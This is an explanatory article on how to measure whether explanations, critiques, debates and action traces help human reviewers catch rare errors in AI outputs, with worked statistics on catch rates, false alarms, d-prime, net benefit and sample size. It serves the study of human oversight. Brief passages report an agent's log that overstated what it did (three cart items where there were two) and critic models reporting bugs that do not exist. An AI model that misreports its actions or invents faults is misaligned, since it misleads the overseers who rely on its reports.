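# Measuring Whether Explanations Help Humans Catch Rare Model Errors

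## What a reviewer faces when the model is usually right

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system produces and stepping in when something is wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, count error detection among its aims, in which a person identifies a faulty output and decides whether to override it. Developers often try to help by putting an explanation next to the output, such as the model's reasons for its answer or a list of possible faults. Whether explanations help people find errors is an empirical question, and it gets harder to study as the model improves because there are fewer errors to find.

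In software, a patch (a proposed change to a program) can pass every automated test and still be wrong. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, counted 14,446 patches by 39 coding agents that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software issues, and were therefore scored as solved. Of these, 18.6% failed a stricter set of tests. Some of the stricter tests check for behavior that the original issue didn't specify, so the share of patches that are actually wrong may be lower.

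Suppose, as an invented example, that a better model writes 1,000 patches, 10 of which contain a serious hidden defect. A reviewer, meaning the person who decides whether an output is right or wrong, accepts or rejects each patch. Reviewers who see only the patch reject 30% of the defective patches and wrongly reject 5% of the sound ones. Reviewers who also see an explanation reject 45% of the defective patches and 7% of the sound ones. With only 10 defective patches, the increase from 30% to 45% means rejecting four or five of them instead of three, and luck alone could easily produce a difference of that size.

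### What counts as an explanation

An explanation, in the sense used here, is anything that accompanies an output to help the reviewer judge it. Much research on explainable AI uses the word more narrowly, for an account of how the model arrived at its output. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, use it for the supporting details that come with an answer, and they assume nothing about whether those details match what happened inside the model. The looser sense suits the question better, since a comment can lead a reviewer to a defect without revealing anything about the model's workings. The main kinds are these:

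- A rationale argues for the output. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates a model's answer to an engineering entrance exam problem, and one group also got a text arguing that the answer was correct.
- A critique points out possible faults in an output instead of defending it. One example comes from McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. ChatGPT had written a function that was supposed to open files only inside the directory "/safedir", and the function checked this by looking at how the file's path began. A second model commented that a directory with a similar name would get past the check.
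- In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argue over claims about little-known technologies, for instance whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words.
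- Cited evidence points to something outside the output. Kim and colleagues added clickable links to some of a model's answers, so that participants could open the source and read it.
- Highlighting marks the parts of an output that deserve a closer look. For *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), 30 programmers worked with a code-completion tool, and one version of it highlighted the pieces of code that a programmer would most probably need to edit.
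- An action trace records what an AI agent did. The web-browsing agent that Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied left behind its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, and believed it. The cart held two.

These kinds of explanation can be combined. For example, Palod and colleagues also tried a text with arguments both for and against the answer, which is both a rationale and a critique. In the example of the 1,000 patches, a rationale for one patch might be that it checks for an empty list before reading from the list, so the old crash cannot recur. A critique of the same patch might be that the program still crashes when there is no list at all.

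### Four ways a review can end

A patch is either defective or sound, and the reviewer either rejects or accepts it. That gives four outcomes. The counts below are for the 1,000 patches when reviewers have no explanation.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong (10 patches) | Caught error: 3 | Missed error: 7 |
| Output is right (990 patches) | False alarm: about 50 | Correct acceptance: about 940 |

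The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers reject, here 3 of 10, or 30%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that reviewers reject, here about 50 of 990, or 5%. Error prevalence is the share of outputs shown to a reviewer that are wrong, here 1%. The catch rate and the false-alarm rate each use only one row of the table, so a change in prevalence does not automatically change either of them, though it may change how reviewers behave.

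Published studies use different terms for these quantities, and some use the same term with a different meaning. Shen and colleagues report "false success", the share of wrong patches that a reviewer accepts, which is 100% minus the catch rate. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models how people take advice from an AI and treats correct advice as the signal to detect, so its "false alarm" is a wrong answer that the person accepted, which is a missed error in the table above.

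Why bother with two rates? Because a reviewer can reach a catch rate of 100% by rejecting everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for decisions on noisy evidence, offers a way to separate skill from mere readiness to reject, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. The idea is that every output leaves the reviewer with some amount of suspicion. Wrong outputs arouse more of it on average, but the two groups overlap: some sound patches look odd and some defective ones look clean. The reviewer rejects an output once suspicion passes a certain level, the decision threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion that wrong outputs arouse and the average that right ones arouse:

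d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. For the reviewers without explanations, z(30%) is −0.52 and z(5%) is −1.64, which makes d′ 1.12. The average defective patch looks 1.12 standard deviations more suspicious to them than the average sound one. A d′ of zero would mean that they reject defective and sound patches at the same rate. (The formula assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread in both groups, which is convenient and only roughly true.)

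If the same reviewers become warier and reject half of the defective patches while d′ stays at 1.12, they will also reject about 13% of the sound patches, or about 130 instead of 50. They catch two more defects but are no better at telling defective patches from sound ones.

An explanation can change either quantity. It might raise d′ by showing the reviewer where the fault lies, or it might only make the reviewer more trusting or more suspicious in general. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a case of added suspicion, based on 4,551 judgments by language models checking other AI work for compliance. Elaborate traces of procedure did not make these overseers miss errors, but did make some of them reject correct work. People may react differently, but a researcher who had counted only missed errors in this study would have concluded that the traces did no harm.

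### A weaker reviewer and a rare error

A good model is hard to check for two reasons. The first is that the reviewer may be worse at the task than the model, and so unable to redo the work and compare results. A strong reviewer with enough time can do this, but it is slow. Contractors in the study by McAleese and colleagues took a median of about fifty minutes to review one piece of code, and at that pace 1,000 patches would take more than 800 hours.

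Experts can also be wrong where the model is right. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) tested AI agents on theoretical physics problems for which experts had supplied solutions. The evaluators at first marked several answers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong. When they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and in each of these cases Astra's answer was right. Such errors also affect measurement, because a study using the original solutions as ground truth would have credited a reviewer with catching an error for rejecting one of those correct answers.

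A reviewer who cannot redo the work has to judge it by other evidence, such as whether the argument is coherent, whether a cited source supports the claim, or how often the model has been right before. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that effective oversight requires "epistemic access", meaning sufficient knowledge of the situation. They also note the irony that developers build many AI systems to outdo the same human experts who then have to oversee them.

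The easy strategy for a reviewer in this position is to answer the questions they know and defer to the model on the rest, as *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes. The paper's reanalysis of an earlier experiment suggests that this strategy may explain part of that experiment's good results. A person and a model working this way can outscore either alone. But the person contributes only where they already knew the answer, and the questions where this helps become fewer as models improve.

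The other difficulty is that defects are rare, which would be a problem even for an excellent reviewer. The right decision on 990 of the 1,000 patches is to accept, so review can only help on the other ten, and nobody knows beforehand which ten those are. A reviewer who handles 20 patches a day will see a defective one about once a working week and, at a catch rate of 30%, will catch one about every three weeks, which provides very little practice or feedback. Rarity may also dull attention, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that, partly for this reason, the effort of checking highly accurate output can rise as the model improves.

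A reviewer may be unable to solve the problem, and the model's errors may be rare, but these two difficulties can occur separately. Palod and colleagues deliberately chose participants who could not solve the exam problems, but half of the answers those participants saw were wrong, so errors were not rare. An expert who proofreads a reliable model's simple arithmetic rarely sees an error but can check every answer.

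### What always accepting scores

A reviewer who accepts all 1,000 patches without opening them is right 990 times, an accuracy of 99%, but catches no defects. The accuracy a reviewer would get by always accepting the model's answer is called the deference baseline, and it equals the model's own accuracy. The reviewers in the example who read the patches and catch three defects score only about 94%, because their false alarms outnumber their catches. So accuracy, the most familiar measure, ranks a reviewer who reads nothing above reviewers who catch some of the defects.

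Palod and colleagues made half of the answers in their experiment wrong. Their reason was that with a near-perfect model, people who trust every answer are right most of the time, and every kind of explanation appears to work whether or not anyone is evaluating the answers.

Real reviewers do fall below the deference baseline. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year medical students, to classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. In the first block of recordings, the AI was right 90% of the time and the participants about 81%, so they would have done better by copying it. The researchers then lowered the AI's reliability to 60%, then 50%, then zero. In those later blocks the same participants scored above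 the AI, although only 12.5% of them said afterwards, unprompted, that they had noticed it getting worse. Whether a reviewer beats the baseline therefore depends at least as much on the model as on the reviewer.

### How an explanation could help or harm

The best reason to expect explanations to help is that they can make a claim easier to check. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give the example of an AI that reports that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person can confirm this only by solving the maze, but if the AI also highlights a path, the person can trace it in a few seconds. The explanation helps less if the path runs into a wall, since another path may exist. In code review, the nearest equivalent is a critique that names an input on which the patch fails, because the reviewer can run the program on that input. Fok and Weld think that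 most tasks are not like the maze and that explanations seldom allow this kind of check.

When a reviewer cannot check an answer, an explanation may only make a wrong one more persuasive. A busy reviewer who reads a fluent note that the patch handles empty lists has a reason not to test that case. Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. A critique can cause the opposite error, since a model can report a bug that doesn't exist and persuade the reviewer to reject a sound patch.

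### Where a study can find enough errors

To find out which of these effects is stronger, a researcher needs many more than ten errors, and there are three main ways to get them. The first is to plant errors in the outputs. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) did this in *EduPanel*, replacing some of an AI judge's scores for teaching videos with scores at least two points away. The second is to over-sample natural errors, the mistakes a model made in ordinary use, to create an enriched sample. Shen and colleagues tested AI reviewers on 90 patches, of which 55 were wrong, compared with about 17% in the pool they drew from. The third is sandwiching, which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) took up in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* from a proposal by Ajeya Cotra. Non-experts oversee a model that is better than they are, on tasks hard enough that it still errs often,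 and stronger experts score the result.

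## Choosing what to measure

However a researcher finds enough errors, they have to decide in advance which number will count as success. For the 1,000 patches in the example, the verdict on the explanations depends on that choice. (The fractions below are averages over many batches of 1,000.)

| Per 1,000 patches, 10 of them defective | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Defects caught | 3 | 4.5 |
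| False alarms | 49.5 | 69.3 |
| Accuracy | 94.4% | 92.5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.12 | 1.35 |

With explanations, reviewers catch one and a half more defective patches and wrongly flag about 20 more sound ones. They therefore make about 18 more mistakes, and their accuracy falls. But d′ rises, so they have become better at telling the two apart.

### Why accuracy is the wrong main outcome

Accuracy counts a missed defect and a false alarm equally. With 99 sound patches for every defective one, it mostly measures how well reviewers judge sound patches. Catching all ten defects instead of none, with no new false alarms, would raise a reviewer's accuracy by one percentage point, while halving their 50 or so false alarms and catching no more defects would raise it by two and a half.

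Whether explanations improve accuracy also depends on the share of patches that are defective. If half of the patches were defective and reviewers behaved exactly as before, their accuracy would be 62.5% without explanations and 69% with them. The two conditions tie when about 12% of the patches are defective. Two laboratories could therefore run the same experiment without error and publish opposite conclusions because they used different shares of defective patches.

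Accuracy can mislead even when a test is balanced. The entry on signal detection theory in OECS, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes two hypothetical people who take a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces. One correctly classifies 84% of each kind. The other recognizes 98% of the old faces but also calls half of the new ones old, for an average accuracy of 74%. Both have a d′ of 2.0, so they distinguish old faces from new ones equally well and differ only in how readily they say "old".

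A rise in accuracy can also hide a failure to catch errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly. On questions it had answered incorrectly, the gain was 5.3 points, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The pooled results show a large improvement, but most of it came from people following the AI when it was right. Every study of this kind should report results separately for questions the AI got right and those it got wrong, which requires no extra data.

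### What a missed defect has to cost

Whether one and a half catches are worth 20 false alarms depends on what each mistake costs. Let M be the cost of a missed defect and F the cost of a false alarm. Without explanations, 1,000 patches cost 7M + 49.5F in mistakes. With explanations they cost 5.5M + 69.3F. The explanations pay when

1.5M > 19.8F, or M > 13.2F.

So one missed defect has to cost more than about 13 false alarms. For any error prevalence p, the condition is

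M / F > (1 − p) / p × (rise in false-alarm rate) / (rise in catch rate),

which here gives 99 × 0.02 / 0.15 = 13.2. If a false alarm costs a developer half an hour of rechecking, a missed defect has to cost more than six and a half hours. A defect that corrupts customers' records would easily do so.

The team could also accept every patch unread, which produces no false alarms and a total loss of 10M. Reviewers with explanations do better than this only if M is above 15.4F, and reviewers without them only if M is above 16.5F. At a ratio of 14, explanations improve review, but the team should still skip review and accept every patch.

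The calculation should also include reading time. If each explanation takes an extra minute to read, reviewing 1,000 patches takes almost 17 hours longer. At half an hour per false alarm, the break-even point rises from 13 false alarms to about 35.

Medical researchers typically convert such ratios into probability thresholds. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Experts often recommend advanced surgery when that probability is at least 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each malignant tumor. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds between 5% and 40%. A ratio of 13 means rejecting a patch when its probability of being defective exceeds 7%.

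Van Calster and colleagues recommend a measure called net benefit, which is the number of defects caught minus the number of false alarms, with each false alarm weighted by its harm relative to that of a missed defect. If missing one defect is as bad as raising 20 false alarms, the reviewers in the example have a net benefit of 3 − 49.5/20, or about 0.5 defects per 1,000 patches, without explanations and about 1.0 with them. Accepting every patch has a net benefit of zero. Since people will disagree about the ratio, a researcher can ask the software's owners for a plausible range before the study and report net benefit across it.

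The break-even point is very sensitive to prevalence. *Beyond Accuracy*, the study of language models as overseers, calculates the break-even point for a sample in which half of the items are wrong. A detailed trace cut the miss rate from 1.4% to zero but raised the false-alarm rate from 39% to 60%, so it was worth using only if a miss was more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If 1% of the items were wrong and the miss and false-alarm rates stayed the same, a miss would have to be nearly 1,500 times as bad.

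### Two rates, d′ and the area under the curve

The catch rate and the false-alarm rate are the most useful numbers to publish, because costs and prevalence differ between teams and readers can combine the two rates with their own figures. When both rates rise, it's hard to tell at a glance whether reviewers have become more skilled or just warier. In the example, they have become both. If they had only lowered their decision threshold until they rejected 7% of sound patches, with d′ still at 1.12, they would have caught 36% of the defects. The catch rate rose to 45%, and the additional nine points come from better discrimination.

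Sensitivity separates the two, but it is unreliable when errors are few. The function z is undefined at 0% and 100%, and a reviewer who sees only four defective patches will often score one or the other. The usual correction, which OECS describes, adds or removes half a case, so a reviewer who caught none of the four gets a catch rate of 12.5%. Much of that reviewer's d′ then comes from the correction. The formula also assumes equal spread. That assumption can fail if some defects are obvious and others nearly invisible, and a change in threshold alone can then change d′.

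*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly separates the payoff people lose by following the AI too often or too seldom from the payoff they lose by failing to tell cases apart. It compares both losses with the payoff of a rational decision-maker on the same task.

Another measure uses ratings instead of yes-or-no decisions. Reviewers rate how likely each output is to be wrong, say from 0 to 100. For each possible cut-off, the researcher calculates the catch rate and the false-alarm rate that would result from rejecting every output rated above it. Plotting the catch rate against the false-alarm rate gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output has a higher rating than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance,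 and 1 means that every wrong output is rated above every right one. Under the same assumptions as d′, the AUC for the reviewers in the example rises from about 0.79 to 0.83.

Van Calster and colleagues disagree with researchers who call AUC misleading when errors are rare, because AUC measures ranking and doesn't depend on the proportion of errors. But they add that no AUC value proves a model useful. AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it would stay the same if reviewers divided all their ratings by 100, though a reviewer acting on the new ratings might never reject anything. The curve also covers false-alarm rates of 50% or 80%, which few development teams would tolerate, and explanations could raise the AUC by improving only that part of the curve.

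### Time, confidence and changes of mind

Reviewing time matters for workload, but it is a poor indicator of quality. A reviewer who finishes sooner with an explanation may have found the error sooner or may have stopped looking. Improvement caused by extra time can also be mistaken for a benefit of the explanation. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on software that marks suspicious spots in medical scans, warns of this in studies where doctors read each scan first without the software and then with it. The second reading gives doctors both the marks and more time, and the study may not be able to separate their effects.

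Explanations raise people's confidence more easily than their accuracy. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), people saw answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate, so a researcher who measured success by confidence would have recommended longer explanations. When the wording of the explanations matched the model's internal confidence, people got better at judging its overall accuracy and at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

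General trust is no better as an outcome. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance on AI, notes that people can express high trust in a system without any objective sign that they rely on it appropriately. Averaging ratings over all outputs is misleading, but ratings for each output are still worth collecting because calculating the AUC requires them.

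Many studies of AI advice ask people to answer alone, then show them the AI's answer and count how many change their minds. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes one such measure, which counts how often people who started out wrong switched when the AI was right. This measures how much people gain from a correct model, not how well they catch its errors.

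The opposite case, in which a person with the right answer resists wrong advice, is more relevant. Across ten datasets, *Beyond AI advice* found that people did so 80% of the time. But they also kept their own answer 66% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, so the 80% mostly reflects a tendency to stick with their own answers rather than good error detection. The two figures give a d′ of only about 0.4.

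Measuring whether people change their decisions also misses some of the most important cases. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person's first answer already matches the AI's, researchers cannot infer whether the person relied on the AI. If both answers are wrong, the person would have made the error unaided, and it is probably one of the hardest for them to catch.

### Experts who noticed errors and kept their ratings

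Dong and colleagues measured detection and change of decision on the same judgments and got very different results. Their system, EduPanel, is an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, and gives reasons. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored 12 videos alone. In a second round they saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores. The researchers warned them that the AI could be wrong, but didn't say they had altered some of its scores.

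The main analysis compared 26 planted errors, 9 too generous and 17 too harsh, with 80 correct scores, defined as those within a point of the reference. Average agreement was 2.73 for the planted errors and 3.85 for the correct scores, and the AUC was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.80). If an agreement of 1 or 2 counts as a rejection, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those four points off.

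Yet the experts revised their own scores in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, against 17% of the cases where the AI was right. An expert whose score was sound is right to keep it when the AI's suggestion is bad, so change of decision alone would have understated how often the experts noticed the errors. The worrying revisions are those that moved toward the planted score and away from the reference. They made up 17% of the revisions on planted errors, or roughly 11 of 312 ratings.

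The study can't show whether the AI's reasons helped, because every expert saw them. On the unaltered scores, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points in the second round, but practice could explain this, since there was no comparison round without the AI. The reference scores are another weak point, because they came from one researcher who had read the AI's comments. With references built only from the experts' first-round scores, the AUC hardly changed, but the improvement shrank to between 0.05 and 0.10 points. The detection analysis also left out the AI's natural errors, which were six unaltered scores that were off by more than a point.

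### Rejecting an output and naming its fault

An agreement rating doesn't record why an expert disagreed. An expert who thought an inflated score was too low would count as having caught the error. Similarly, in code review, a patch might make the program crash when there is no list, and a reviewer might reject it because a loop looks slow. The rejection would count as a catch, but the developer could speed up the loop and resubmit the patch without fixing the crash.

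Such lucky catches may be common. Reviewers in the example reject 5% of sound patches, always for mistaken reasons, and could reject a similar share of defective ones for the same reasons. About one in six of their catches would then be lucky. A critique could add more, because a reviewer may reject a defective patch over a bug that the model imagined. Asking reviewers to name the fault is a more direct way to account for luck than correcting for it by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the catch rate. OECS warns that such corrections usually assume that evidence is all or nothing.

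*Beyond Accuracy* did this with its AI overseers and counted "right-reason hits", rejections that named the requirement the output violated. About 98% of the catches qualified. This is probably close to a best case, since each wrong output violated only one requirement and the evidence was always on display. The stated reasons also helped explain the false alarms and pointed to a remedy that a count of rejections alone wouldn't have revealed. When pieces of evidence had no label to show which option they described, the overseers cited that problem in about 60% of the false alarms, and adding labels eliminated the complaint.

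Radiology studies can include location in the score. The FDA lists localization accuracy as a possible measure and wants researchers to define beforehand what counts as a match, for instance whether the reader's mark must overlap the true abnormality. A code study could require the reviewer to name an input on which the patch fails, or to point to the faulty lines and describe what goes wrong. Scorers then need a record of the real faults, such as the expert annotations in the FindTheFlaws datasets.

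Which of the two measures to use depends on what happens after a reviewer rejects a patch. If the patch goes to an expert for a full examination, a vague but justified suspicion is enough. If it goes back to the model or a developer with the reviewer's comment, the comment has to be right.

### What to fix in advance

With this many measures, a researcher who chooses after seeing the data can probably find one that favors the explanations. The FDA recommends fixing the outcomes before the study starts, with a summary of the ROC curve in the primary analysis and the catch rate and false-alarm rate (in medical terms, sensitivity and one minus specificity) as secondary outcomes. This is a good default for research on whether explanations help people tell wrong outputs from right ones. A team deciding whether to adopt explanations should make net benefit the primary outcome, since a higher AUC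 does little good if reviewers don't act on their improved judgments.

The same data can serve both purposes if the reviewer answers three questions about each output, in this order:

1. Do you accept or reject it?
2. How likely is it to be wrong, from 0 to 100?
3. If you reject it, what is the fault?

The decision comes first because the FDA wants both rates to come from explicit decisions, not from ratings that the researcher converts afterwards. The EduPanel experts never said they would reject a score; the researchers inferred it from low agreement. Software can record the time automatically. The written plan should also state the range of cost ratios, the prevalence expected in ordinary use, the rule for scoring a named fault, and the smallest improvement that would matter, which determines how many errors the study needs.

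The results should include raw counts for each group, such as 45 of 100 defective patches rejected and 70 of 1,000 sound ones, so that others can redo the calculations. Confidence intervals should account for differences between reviewers as well as between outputs. Any accuracy figure should appear next to the deference baseline. The share of rejections that are justified needs particular care because it depends on prevalence. With explanations, it is about 87% when half of the patches are defective and about 6% when 1% are.

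It also helps to decide beforehand how to interpret a result in which only one measure improves. If only the AUC rises, reviewers can see the difference between good and bad outputs but aren't acting on it, and clearer instructions about when to reject may be enough. If only the catch rate rises, the explanations have probably just made reviewers warier, and asking them to be stricter might have had the same effect with less effort.

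## Calculating how many errors and reviewers are needed

How many defective patches does a study need if it is to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 30% to 45%? The simplest case has two separate groups of reviewers, one with explanations and one without, and treats every judgment as independent of all the others. The number of judgments of wrong outputs that each group needs is

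n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. The value z₁ sets how often the study would find a difference when there is none, and it is 1.96 for the usual 5% level. The value z₂ sets the statistical power, which is the chance that the study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For 80% power it is 0.842. In the example,

n = 2.802² × (0.21 + 0.2475) / 0.15² ≈ 160.

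The 2018 *Statistical primer* on sample size gives a slightly longer formula, which averages the two catch rates in one of its terms. With that formula, the answer becomes 163. The difference doesn't matter, because both rates are guesses at this stage.

These 160 judgments are all of wrong outputs. If 1% of patches are defective and patches are not selected for defects, each group has to review 16,000 patches. At 50 minutes per patch, the median in the study by McAleese and colleagues, that takes about 13,300 hours per group, or more than 13 years of full-time work for the two groups together. If half of the patches are defective, each group needs only 320 reviews, or about 267 hours. At the 1% rate, if each group reviews only 1,000 patches, ten of them defective, the chance of detecting the rise is about 10%.

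The number of judgments needed depends heavily on the size of the improvement. A rise half as large, from 30% to 37.5%, would take about 620 judgments per group. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) recommends starting from the smallest effect that would matter in practice, rather than the effect found in a pilot study. For the patches, that effect depends on how bad a missed defect is compared with a false alarm. If a missed defect is as bad as 20 false alarms and explanations raise the false-alarm rate by two points, explanations are worthwhile only if they raise the catch rate by at least 99 × 0.02 / 20, or about 10 points. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% takes about 350 judgments per group.

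False alarms require a separate calculation. By the same formula, detecting a rise from 5% to 7% takes about 2,200 judgments of sound patches per group. A study that reviews 16,000 patches has far more than that, but in the study where half of the patches are defective, each group judges only 160 sound ones. That sample is only large enough to detect a rise from 5% to about 14%, so a finding of "no significant increase in false alarms" would be weak evidence against a smaller rise.

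### Eight opinions about one defect

The formula assumes that each judgment adds as much information as the one before. Suppose each group gets its 160 judgments from only 20 distinct defects, with eight reviewers judging each one. All eight will probably catch a glaring defect and miss a nearly invisible one, so the eighth judgment of the same defect adds much less information than the first judgment of a new one.

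Judgments by the same reviewer also resemble each other, because some reviewers are better than others. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers work with a coding agent that sometimes wrote code with a defect the available tests did not reveal. Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of these defects and advanced programmers 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people. The defects varied even more than the people did, with catch rates from 8% to 75%. A researcher therefore has to allow for variation among both reviewers and defects, in addition to chance.

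The usual allowance is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the sample a study needs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of judgments per error, and ICC is the intraclass correlation coefficient, the share of the variation in judgments due to differences between errors. For yes-or-no judgments with an average catch rate of 30%, an ICC of 0.3 means that the catch rates of individual errors have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. With eight judgments per error, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.3 = 3.1. The 160 judgments are worth about 52 independent ones, and the study's power falls from 80% to about 36%.

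Recruiting more reviewers to judge the same 20 defects hardly helps. However many reviewers there are, their judgments are equivalent to at most 20 / 0.3, or about 67, independent ones, and the power never exceeds 44%. A group needs more than 48 distinct defects for its judgments to be equivalent to 160 independent ones, regardless of the number of reviewers. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, point out that many researchers expect enough participants to guarantee adequate power and are surprised that it can level off far below 100%. They cite a review of lie-detection research in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 people for them to judge.

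The ICC is hard to guess, and values from other fields can mislead. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (2026) gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10 for teaching delivered to whole programs or clinical sites. The ICC is likely to be higher for eight reviewers of one defect, because they are all looking at the same lines of code, while students at one site still differ in many ways. A researcher who borrowed an ICC of 0.05 would treat the 160 judgments as equivalent to about 119 independent ones instead of 52.

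For yes-or-no outcomes, some statistical programs report the ICC on the scale of the judgments themselves and others on an underlying continuous scale, a distinction that *Intracluster correlation coefficients for neonatal trials* (2026) makes explicit. The design effect for a catch rate requires the ICC on the judgment scale. An ICC of 0.3 on that scale corresponds to nearly 0.5 on the continuous scale.

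Clustering by reviewer adds a similar term to the design effect. If each reviewer judges eight defects and the ICC for reviewers is 0.1, the design effect grows by 7 × 0.1 to 3.8, and the 160 judgments carry about as much information as 42 independent ones.

Ignoring clustering during the analysis makes weak evidence look stronger. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had ended in a visible failure. They caught 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. A test that treated all 35 tasks as independent gave a p-value of 0.023, but the tasks came from only 18 people, and a test that accounted for this gave 0.046. The researchers rightly relied on the second test.

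### Showing the same errors in both groups

So far each group has had its own 20 defects. One set may be easier by chance, and the researcher would then attribute the resulting difference in catch rates to the explanations. If both groups judge the same 20 defects, the difficulty of each defect affects both catch rates and cancels out of the comparison.

Variation in how much the explanations help doesn't cancel. A critique that names an input on which the patch crashes may raise the catch rate for that defect from 30% to 90%, while a critique of another patch may discuss a harmless variable name and distract reviewers from the real fault. In Judd and colleagues' terms, showing each error in both conditions removes the "intercept" variance (differences in how easy the errors are to catch) but leaves the "slope" variance (differences in how much the condition changes the catch rate).

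How much power this recovers depends on the slope variance. Take 160 judgments per group on the same 20 defects, and leave differences between reviewers aside for now. If the explanations raised the catch rate for every defect by exactly 15 points, power would be about 92%. If the gain averages 15 points but has a standard deviation of 15 points across defects, power is about 77%, and with a standard deviation of 20 it is about 66%. (These figures, like those below, rest on a normal approximation that is slightly optimistic when there are few errors.)

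Sharing errors between groups therefore makes a small set more informative, but the study still needs a variety of errors. With five shared defects and a gain that varies by 20 points between defects, power stays below 40% even with unlimited reviewers. Leaving the slope variance out of the analysis could give a smaller p-value, but the result would then apply only to those five defects, and the model may have happened to write unusually good critiques of two of them. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) showed that analyses can be substantially biased if they ignore variation among the items people respond to. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* (2015), by the same three researchers, argued that anyone repeating such an experiment should use new items, and often more of them.

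Researchers can also raise power by making the errors more alike, for instance by using only mistakes in loop boundaries, because the catch rates and gains will vary less. But the study will then provide no evidence about whether explanations help reviewers catch other errors, such as missing permission checks or corrupted records.

### Who reviews what, and under which condition

In a between-person design, each reviewer works either with explanations or without them. Nobody in the comparison group sees an explanation, so experience in one condition can't affect performance in the other, but the better reviewers may end up in one group by chance. In a within-person design, every reviewer works both ways, which cancels differences in general skill and leaves only differences in how much each person benefits from explanations.

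Within-person designs are open to carry-over, in which one part of the session changes how reviewers behave in the next. After reading a few critiques about how empty lists are handled, a reviewer may start checking this without help. That raises the catch rate without explanations, so the study underestimates their benefit. Carry-over can also make the study overestimate the benefit, if reviewers get used to having faults pointed out and stop looking for themselves.

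Within one session, the programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues went from fixing 28% of the hidden defects in the first round to 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them the results of the first. The comparison of 12 in 24 with 1 in 11 suggests that a visible failure made people more careful only briefly, though 11 tasks are too few to be confident about this. Varying the order of conditions between people, as the researchers did, balances out general practice and fatigue. It cannot correct for carry-over that runs mainly in one direction, for instance if explanations teach reviewers something but working alone does not. Researchers can check for this by comparing the conditions again using only the first half of each session, before anyone has switched. That comparison has less statistical power, but a very different result would suggest carry-over.

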